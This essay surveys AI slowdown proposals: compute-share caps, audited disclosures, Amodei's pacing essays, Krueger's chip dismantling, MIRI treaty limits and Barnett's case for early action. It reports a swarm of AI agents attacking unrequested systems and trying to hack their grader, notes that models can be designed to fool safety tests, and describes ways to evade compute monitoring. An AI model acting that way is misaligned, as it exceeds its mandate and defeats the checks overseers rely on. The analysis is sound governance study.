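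### Capping the share of computing spent on research

The AI Futures Project would regulate how a company uses its chips rather than how many it has. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than a fixed share of their computing to make AI more capable. The rest could go to serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse.

An invented company illustrates this. Before the cap, it uses 66% of its computing to improve capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also supplies training data. Another 19% serves customers without feeding back into training. Under a cap of 20%, the share for customers rises to 51%, safety research and other harmless work grows from 4% to 11%, and the share for misuse filters also grows. Because customers would get more computing than before, the plan is easier to win support for than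 a halt. The company could also keep earning money from its existing models.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean the period in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to put a more durable arrangement in place, either a halt or a longer slowdown. One of the two arrangements they name is "Plan S", the MIRI treaty.

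The cap can't itself serve as a halt, because it limits only the share of a company's computing that goes to research. A company that went from 66% to 15% would have to cut its research computing to less than a quarter of its previous level. If it then bought enough chips to multiply its total computing by 4.4, it could do as much research computing as before and still comply. The cap also sets no maximum model size, though larger models would use more of the allowance.

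The group had already considered stricter versions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that the US government could begin with a temporary pause in which companies had to use all their computing for inference. This would be an unusual kind of halt, since it would allow no training but let any number of chips run existing models. After the pause, companies would devote at least 70% of their computing to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about whether a project counted as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then have little reason to hide capabilities work there, because its competitors could read it.

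Lifland and colleagues wrote this shortly after publishing *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. In Plan A the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but by August the group thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation. They think the same tools, with some changes, are promising for an international agreement. A treaty using them would divide computing by use and let data centres of any size keep serving customers under audit. Unlike the MIRI draft, it would not limit the size of training runs.

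### Audited disclosures

A rule about shares works only if outsiders can check how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean call their method "verified compute allocation disclosures". The company logs every job, including its chip hours, chip type, user, and the model or data involved. Human reviewers and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

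Any job that makes AI more capable counts towards the cap, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes preparing data, experimenting with training methods, training better models, and the company's own use of AI to help with any of these. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the category precisely.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in a longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies report every two weeks. Each report would include an estimate of its own error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company counts as harmless, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. They want companies to publish the reports where false statements have legal consequences, such as in financial filings. Staff might still come to label research as harmless without intending to lie. Dean and Larsen think the basic method isn't robust enough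 to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a firm that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

A week earlier, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, had argued that nearly every measure short of shutting off the chips needs such audits. A company can try to evade any rule by using computers that the auditors don't know about or by describing the forbidden work as something else. A government that requires approval for large training runs has to know that no unapproved run is under way elsewhere. A government that only requires safety precautions faces the same problem, because it has to stop companies that don't take them. Lifland reports medium confidence in these arguments. He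 thinks the disclosures need independent verification but don't have to be public.

His point applies to the low floor as well, since inspectors under the MIRI draft would also have to account for every large cluster and check what it was doing. But the lower limit on training would make their audits simpler, because they would only need to know whether a chip was training a model and how much computing the run had used. An auditor of the 15% cap would also need to know what an experiment was for, and a researcher can honestly describe the same experiment as work on safety or on capabilities.

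Lifland also criticises rules that delay training runs but don't restrict research. Researchers would keep finding better methods, which would accumulate unused until the next approved run and then produce a sudden jump in capabilities. He calls this a software overhang. Other countries could also steal the methods in the meantime. The problem is serious for the plans with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, because better methods would keep raising what a legal run could produce. MIRI would ban the research. The AI Futures Project would reduce the computing available for it, which requires no rules about what scientists may think or publish but lets some of the research continue.

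### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei made the most prominent case for slowing AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies take the time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet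 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could have done little with the time. He compares studying the safety of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn something from them. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

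On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and that the technology has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Axios reported on the essay the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

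He proposes laws on risk assessment, independent testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. These proposals set no maximum size for a model. Unlike a halt, they also don't set a minimum amount of computing that stays legal.

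The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the waiting period but calculates that it would achieve little by itself. Even if companies applied it to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are midpoints of wide ranges.

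Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller. It promised to try a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company keeps to it throughout. It also delayed a model's initial training by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research continued during the six weeks, so this is a small example of the overhang he described.

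The mathematician Olle Häggström was blunter. Before the sequel appeared, he used the same image as MIRI, a car in fog near a cliff, and compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the 50 to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of models once AI can improve itself, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks.

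The waits could be lengthened or combined with a cap on research computing. Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) rate such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. A cap slows research at once, while a wait has more lasting benefits, so they prefer to use both if politics allows.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how hard it is to make the risks very small. Amodei suggests the right choices can do it, and in September he thought a wait of a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks reaching a very low risk would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume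 development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

Both sides therefore need to know how long the United States could slow down alone. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States' real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that this advantage will matter more as AI systems take over the research. On that view, the country might lose little or no speed overall by pacing. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, including China pooling its chips while American companies cannot, and export controls breaking down. But even a large lead in chips allows only a slowdown that ends before China catches up. If safe development takes as long as Lifland expects, China has to slow down too, and each country has to find out how the other is using its chips.

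## The case for removing the chips

If nobody had AI chips, governments would not need to find out how their rivals were using them. The AI researcher David Krueger makes this case in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026). By "easier" he means an easier way to reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. His claim is narrower than his title because he compares only how hard the agreements would be to monitor and enforce. He leaves out how politically difficult it would be to get governments to sign them and to give up AI services.

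### What Krueger would dismantle

Krueger had sketched the plan in April 2026 in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post he wrote for a daily blogging event. Governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Only a few companies would be involved. By Krueger's account, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind, and China's SMIC is further behind. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany are all American allies or partners, so Krueger thinks governments could easily close the plants if they wanted to.

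Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* anticipated this idea, arguing that global regulation of chip factories could delay the emulation of human brains on computers because the factories are few, expensive and vulnerable to state action.

Under Krueger's plan, governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unrecorded chips, perhaps at well above the market price. Countries would check one another's compliance. They might also have to keep former chip engineers under surveillance, so that nobody restarted the work in secret. Krueger says this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

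Krueger doesn't specify which chips he would remove. One reader asked whether he wanted to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phones and laptops to remain on sale. Krueger thinks consumers could give up a decade of progress in AI hardware without losing much besides AI. But Scher and colleagues point out that some processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Governments could close those production lines and lose the smartphone chips too, or keep the lines open and post inspectors there.

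### Chips that go missing

Krueger's first worry about a treaty that permits chips is that a country could secretly keep back part of each delivery or build a hidden factory. Krueger also fears that even an accidental loss could start a dispute that escalates quickly to war. If a shipment disappeared in the United States, for example, China would have to trust that the Americans had really lost it.

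He admits that finding the chips is a problem under any agreement. Dismantling would still require a full count at the start, but factories would ship no new chips afterwards. Any hidden chips would also age, and Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years.

The MIRI draft deals with diversion by tracking each chip from the factory until it is installed in a monitored facility. It describes this as feasible because probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips, although China is developing its own supply chain. The draft would also let the Executive Council cap yearly production.

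Neither approach makes a hidden stock of chips harmless. Carlsmith (2026) warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that any computing power that escapes a halt becomes more potent as algorithms improve. Suppose half of a hidden stock broke down in three years while methods became three times as efficient each year. The surviving half could then do what would have taken more than 13 times the original stock with the original methods. Methods would probably improve more slowly with few chips available for experiments, which favours dismantling.

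### Agreeing on what to permit

A treaty that permits some computing needs a list of permitted uses. The simplest list allows people to run existing models but forbids training, which Krueger already considers a form of stopping AI. He doubts that governments could also restrict what users ask the models. A user could split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, and this may be easier to hide than to detect.

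The difficulty grows if governments want to approve new systems over time. Krueger says no existing set of tests can show that an AI won't "go rogue", and developers can design a system to fool any particular test. The United States and China would each prefer tests that favoured their own systems, and they might disagree about what counts as safe.

This is a strong argument against plans like Aguirre's that require guarantees of safety. It is weaker against MIRI's thresholds, which don't require judging safety. But American and Chinese officials could disagree about the draft's approved training methods, its exemptions and the power it gives to pause worrying runs.

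Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, draws a similar distinction between "red-lighting" (halting progress) and "green-lighting" (approving further steps). He thinks a halt is easier to design, partly because countries that approve new systems together may have to share their algorithms. He adds that if a halt can't last long, governments will soon need a way to approve safe steps anyway. Dismantling might give them more time to find one, but they would then have to rebuild the factories before they could use it.

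### Progress without training

A ban on training would not stop people from using existing models to improve AI. Krueger compares a model to a person who becomes far more powerful when given new tools and instruction manuals, without learning any new concepts. A model could automate research into better software tools and better ways of using AI with them.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially in this way. Amodei has since described AI helping to build its successors, so Krueger's point is stronger against a treaty signed at the end of 2026 than it was against the same text when MIRI wrote it.

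Removing chips would limit such research but not end it. Copies of published models would survive on ordinary storage drives, but people would have far fewer machines to run them on. A laboratory that could have run thousands of copies at once might be able to run only a few.

### Leaving the agreement

A government that has kept its chips can renounce the treaty and start using them the same day. Krueger notes that training a stronger model might take months, but he considers that too little time to settle a tense dispute between great powers. If the violator only had to fine-tune an existing model or use it in a forbidden way, the warning time could shrink to days or even seconds. A country without chips or factories would have to rebuild the supply chain first, which would probably give others years to negotiate.

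Scher and colleagues concede that removing the chips would give a longer warning. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain. By contrast, a country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. But Scher and colleagues doubt that the longer warning clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips. They rely instead on good monitoring and on other governments' willingness to intervene.

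That willingness may be the weak point. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would restrain software while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, that hardware would speed up an intelligence explosion by a factor of about 25 in 2033 or 600 in 2040. The MIRI draft would permit much less growth, but any chips it left in place would carry the same kind of risk.

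Plan A tries to deter violations by putting each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race. An attack would also have to destroy the chip factories, or the United States could soon replace what it had lost.

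This supports Krueger's preference for removing the chips before a crisis. But governments that would hesitate to destroy valuable hardware after a violation would have even less reason to do so before one. Forethought itself leans towards a milder policy that bans new chips and factories and lets software advance slowly. One of its reasons is that governments can add computing later more easily than they can destroy it.

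The longer warning also depends on the original count of chips being complete. A government that had hidden some chips would not have to rebuild anything, and its stock might be the largest left in the world. Under Plan A, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with legal ones. After dismantling, there would be no legal projects to stay ahead of a covert one.

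### Why MIRI would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues want to preserve existing AI services, and they also regard the chips as a reason for countries to join. Under their draft, members may own and make AI chips under supervision but refuse to sell them to outsiders. Dismantling the chips reverses this incentive, because members give up theirs and a country that stays out keeps whatever it has. Krueger's payments would compensate companies and owners, but a state would gain little from membership except safety. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in the others.

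Krueger answers that the lost benefits don't matter if the treaty that preserves them can't work. MIRI partly accepts this. Its draft requires owners to switch chips off when inspectors can't verify their use, and its commentary suggests banning all production of AI chips if tracking them proves infeasible. Even that ban would need inspectors to confirm that each factory had closed or was making only other kinds of chips.

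The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether monitoring can work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both countries, that could analyse data without exposing secrets. Krueger objects that such controls are immature and that the United States or China could probably subvert them. Until the equipment is ready, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors at each site or on switching the chips off. Switching them off would avoid the need to monitor permitted uses, but a government that quit the treaty could switch them on again.

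### Complementary tools and secret work

David Manheim, a co-author of the verification report, largely agrees with Krueger but thinks Krueger's title is needlessly confrontational. Manheim (2026) argues in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* that domestic law is the right tool for fraud, discrimination and liability, but that no country can end an international race by regulating itself. Research supplies the tools and measurements, regulation makes companies use them, and treaties reduce the incentive to defect.

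Krueger replied that he hadn't meant to present stopping as an alternative to regulation. He thinks stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, because countries could then follow their own priorities without fear of falling behind. Manheim's point still applies to the dismantling itself. A treaty could commit the Netherlands to closing ASML's plants, but Dutch law would have to make the company comply, and researchers would have to find reliable ways to count and destroy chips. Krueger could still be right that a treaty is easier to enforce once the chips are gone.

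Another objection, from a reader of Krueger's essay, is that a pause would leave AI development to rogue actors or drive it into secret. The reader prefers compulsory safety testing, which would keep the work in companies that outsiders can observe. Krueger's plan partly answers this, because a secret laboratory would need chips and have trouble replacing them. That answer is more convincing for a company than for a state that hid chips before they were counted. The same objection applies to the MIRI draft, but the draft gives a state that wants AI services a legal way to have them, and so less reason to hide chips.

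### The floor after dismantling

Krueger concedes that the effort "is bound to miss something". Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. If the other 1% has a similar mix of hardware, it amounts to about 200,000 of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

Even a nearly perfect search would leave enough chips for a forbidden training run. If inspectors found 99.99% of the chips, about 2,000 would remain. If each ran at half the 8-bit speed of an H100, together they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Someone would first have to collect and connect them, but a cluster that small would be hard to find.

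Inspectors would also have to verify the destruction. The MIRI draft already sets rules for this, because a government could report chips as scrapped but hide them. It counts a broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and it forbids owners from salvaging parts without permission. Dismantling would extend this procedure to every AI chip in the world, and inspectors would need reliable production records to know when they had finished.

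Consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors would remain unless governments collected those too. A thousand home computers have the capacity of roughly 100 to 330 H100s, based on MIRI's comparison of consumer hardware with an H100, but home internet connections are too slow to combine them efficiently with 2025 methods. One commenter on Manheim's post complained that even MIRI's 16-chip limit provides no way to catch training spread over many sites.

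Krueger's plan therefore does have a floor, set by the most powerful chip that people may keep. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their draft measures a cluster's total computing power instead. Current AI chips are recognisable by their large, fast memory and their special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, but designs will change. Krueger accepts that governments might have to collect older hardware too, and that this gets harder the further back they go.

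### What inspectors would have to judge

Dismantling would nevertheless spare inspectors several decisions that the MIRI draft requires:

| Question | MIRI draft | Dismantling |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Every AI chip |
| Which hardware is covered? | Decided by a cluster's speed and memory | Decided for each type of chip |
| Has the owner destroyed the chips? | Broken and surplus chips | Every AI chip |
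| What are the factories making? | Yes | Yes, if they stay open |
| Is anyone doing forbidden research? | AI methods and chip design | Chip development |
| Is a chip training a model or running one? | Yes | No |
| Does a training run use only approved methods? | Yes | No |
| Does a half-trained model have worrying abilities? | Yes | No |
| Does a project deserve an exemption? | Yes | No |

Inspectors would have to make nine kinds of judgement under the MIRI draft, but only five if the chips were dismantled. Licensing plans can add a tenth, whether a finished system is safe enough to release. The four that dismantling removes all concern what software does or what a project is for, the areas where Krueger expects the most disagreement. But the search for hardware would have to be much stricter, because a single H100 would violate a full ban, while the MIRI draft lets an owner keep 16 in a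 private building.

Krueger's sketch also doesn't ban research into better AI methods, so the count of five may be too low. A home computer with a third of an H100's capacity would need about 96 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, after four years the same computer could achieve the same result in 14 months. Governments could try to prevent this by restricting research, which would bring back one of the hardest judgements in the MIRI draft. Or they could keep confiscating progressively weaker computers, which would require searching people's homes and the mass surveillance that Krueger wants to avoid.

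## Does what is permitted stay harmless?

As methods improve, people would be able to train more capable models under any compute limit, whether it is set at home computers or at clusters of 16 H100s. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a limit on training works only if dangerous models need clusters large enough for governments to monitor, and any model that people can train below the limit is harmless. Permission to run existing models depends on a third condition, that none of them is already dangerous. The MIRI draft treats the first two conditions as bets and the third as a judgement about the models of 2025.

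### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of how fast methods improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They began with a formula for a model's error when it predicts text:

error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of real models. Ho and colleagues treated a better method as if it gave the model extra parameters and data. They assumed that these additions grew at a steady rate and looked for the rate that best matched models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance fell to about a third each year.

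Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes a guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year. It also quotes an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues, who used prices for open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) puts the rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Scher fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had needed the least training compute for their level of ability. Barnett cites the whole range of estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold.

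The gap exists partly because Ho and colleagues looked mainly at pre-training, while Scher included post-training, which had become a much larger source of improvement by 2025.

Estimates of how much better methods reduce the need for computing also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier study that measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The amount fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. If the target had been easier, early models could have reached it with a little more computing, and better methods would have seemed to matter less. With a hard target, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the improvement would be credited to methods. Hard targets are the relevant ones for a halt, which is a reason to distrust the lower estimates.

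There are also reasons to distrust the higher estimates. Developers may tune newer models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. Reasoning models also do more computing each time they answer, so some of the computing saved in training is used at inference instead. The data are also poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

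Epoch AI also suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, letting people run existing models would help developers get more out of the small training runs that a halt permits, because they can use a strong model to write or select training data for a small one.

A rate of threefold a year looks too low for planning a treaty, because a government has to worry about every way of reaching a capability with less compute, including post-training and better data. But 60-fold is the top of one analyst's range, and a treaty based on that rate would need revising almost as soon as it took effect.

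### How quickly the floor gives way

Suppose that on the day governments sign, some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about as much as the largest runs of 2025. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so methods must become a hundred times as efficient before a run within the limit can produce it:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

At threefold a year this takes 4.2 years, and at 60-fold it takes 1.1. The same formula gives the time until the capability needs only 10²² FLOP, which anyone may use without permission. It also shows what would happen if governments lowered the 16-chip limit in step with progress:

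| Yearly improvement | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ (the ban) | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²² (no permission needed) | 16-chip limit falls below one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 1.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 8 months |

A home computer with a third of an H100's capacity performs 10²² operations in about 50 weeks. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. For the capability in the example, a single card becomes enough after about eight years at the slow rate and a little over two years at the fast rate.

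The owner of a private cluster who was willing to break the law wouldn't have to wait as long. Starting too early would waste time because the methods would still be inefficient. If the owner chose the best starting date, 16 H100s would finish the model 5.8 years after signing at the slow rate, or 1.9 years after signing at the fast rate.

If the dangerous capability takes 10²⁸ FLOP at signing instead of 10²⁶, the safety margin is 100 times wider, but this delays each of the first two dates by only another 4.2 or 1.1 years.

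These dates depend on progress continuing at its old speed, which might not happen during a halt. One reader of the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever methods would never have been found if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error and wouldn't have run the trials. A halt would make large trials illegal. Another reader made a similar point about the cost of experiments, but still thought that hardware restrictions would eventually stop being enough.

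### What a research ban is meant to change

A ban on AI research is meant to lower the yearly rate. If the ban and the shortage of computing together cut it from threefold to 1.2-fold, the 4.2 years in the example would become 25. No realistic change to the thresholds would gain as much time. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

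He would like the ban to cover only research that makes AI more capable in general or undermines the treaty's other rules, for example by making it easier to train one model across many small sites. Under such a ban, a hospital could keep developing software to read X-rays. He also sees an advantage in how few people can advance the field, since a government could hardly recruit many of them for a secret project without being noticed.

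Even if everyone obeyed the ban, some progress would remain. Researchers can't unlearn what they knew when it was signed, and Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If Epoch AI is right about data, the ban would also have to cover activities that hardly look like research, such as paying experts to write better training examples.

A larger difficulty is that inspectors can't interview an AI system that does research. How serious this is depends on what existing models can achieve.

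### Running a model to do research

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to start before anyone built a system that could automate AI research. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for such a system ranged from 2028 to 2033. In November 2025, they believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

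In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate, based on ratings from its own models, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The share had been 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research in August but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants outsiders to see how far AI is building its own next version.

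Running those agents is inference, because their reading, planning and programming don't change Claude's weights, though the experiments they set up may involve training. The MIRI draft would forbid the research because of its purpose, but an inspector who checked only whether chips were training a model would not object to most of it.

Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't show how much it speeds up the research. If Claude finished that share instantly and helped with nothing else, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

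The evaluation group METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4.

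METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. That makes research with AI roughly 1.6 times as fast as without it, which agrees with what Anthropic said in August. METR was also confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

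One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to the small runs that a halt would permit. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was achieving about 52 times. These speedups are measured against the starting code, which may have been slow, so the test doesn't show that Claude's code is 52 times as fast as the best human code. Some of the gain may also come from keeping the chip busier, which shortens training without reducing the FLOP it uses. But the owner of a small cluster needs to save time, because the 16-chip limit relies on training taking too long.

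The assumption of 2025 therefore no longer holds for the strongest models. A tool that makes research 1.6 times as fast advances it substantially, though people still direct the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

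### A terabyte on sixteen chips

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so a halt could confine Claude to monitored data centres as long as nobody stole the weights. It couldn't confine open-weight models this way, because people have already downloaded copies. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1,000 gigabytes. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep an unmonitored cluster with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model of that size would fit, leaving about 280 gigabytes for the text it was processing.

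The memory limit is meant to hinder training across many sites and does little to stop anyone from running a model. Governments could lower it to 640 gigabytes, the memory of eight H100s, and the full one-terabyte model would no longer fit. Owners could respond by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes a model smaller but somewhat worse. Lowering the limit further to exclude these smaller models would bring it down to cluster sizes that MIRI already considers too small to find.

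Sixteen chips are still poorly suited to research. The model's weights would take up nearly four-fifths of the memory, so the owner couldn't run the model and train anything large at the same time. A second cluster would help, but the draft counts chips working jointly on the same task as one cluster, so the pair would be illegal. The owner could instead let the model design experiments for a few days, then clear the memory to run them. A week of training on 16 H100s reaches 10²² FLOP, enough to try many ideas on very small models.

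### Barnett's case for acting first

Barnett concludes that governments have to restrain AI before anyone trains a dangerous model. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to build a model that would, or could be modified to do either.

His main reason is that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can watch the places where people train such models, but to control the use of a finished model, they would have to find and monitor every cluster able to run it.

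Deleting the model wouldn't help much, because no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Training produces many copies, since developers spread the weights over many chips and regularly save the unfinished model. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware as it ran, and the developer would be best placed to do this. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

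Barnett also expects companies to be especially tempted by models that automate research, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can design a weapon. Nobody knows in advance which model will cross the line, and there may be no clear sign when one does. He therefore advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He stresses that these steps aren't a halt and would cost relatively little.

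### Replies to Barnett

Barnett's definition may already cover existing systems. In August 2026 he still wrote that inference on existing AI would be allowed "since these systems are not catastrophically dangerous". By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led a quarter of the company's research that month. Whether the definition covers Claude depends on how much help counts as substantial. If 1.6 times is enough, Claude crossed the threshold before governments acted, and a treaty signed now would have to monitor what people do with it. Barnett could answer that the threshold is much higher, and that a system reaches it only when it can carry research through to a dangerous successor by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't do this yet and that getting there isn't inevitable.

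Another reply is that research needs computing as well as researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. The author thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times, and that Anthropic's own statement implied about forty. On all three figures, progress speeds up much less than the staff do, presumably because they still have to wait for experiments. During a halt, the wait would be far longer. An open model on 16 chips might produce excellent ideas but be unable to test whether they worked at scale.

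I find this reply the most persuasive for the first few years. It weakens over time, because better methods also reduce the computing that experiments need, and because a state with a hidden cluster of a thousand chips would be less limited by computing than a hobbyist.

A supporter of pacing might object that stopping early would hinder safety research. If Amodei is right that safety researchers learn more from stronger models, a halt that begins before dangerous models exist would leave them with less informative models to study. The objection applies to a halt but not to Barnett's preliminary steps, which would let development continue for now.

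If nobody can recognise the last safe moment, as he argues, nobody can show that it hasn't passed, and the same argument would have called for action five years ago. This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions with small downsides at any time, but a weaker reason for a full halt, which has large downsides, unless there is independent evidence that the danger is close.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

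The risk from small training runs depends mainly on how fast AI improves when computing doesn't grow. Researchers could estimate this rate by training models of the same size with the methods of successive years, all at 10²² FLOP, and then repeating the runs with the data held fixed. If nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the data stayed the same, it came from better data, and a ban on research into algorithms would do little to slow it. If methods improved much more slowly at small scale than they had at large scale, a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP could remain adequate for decades.

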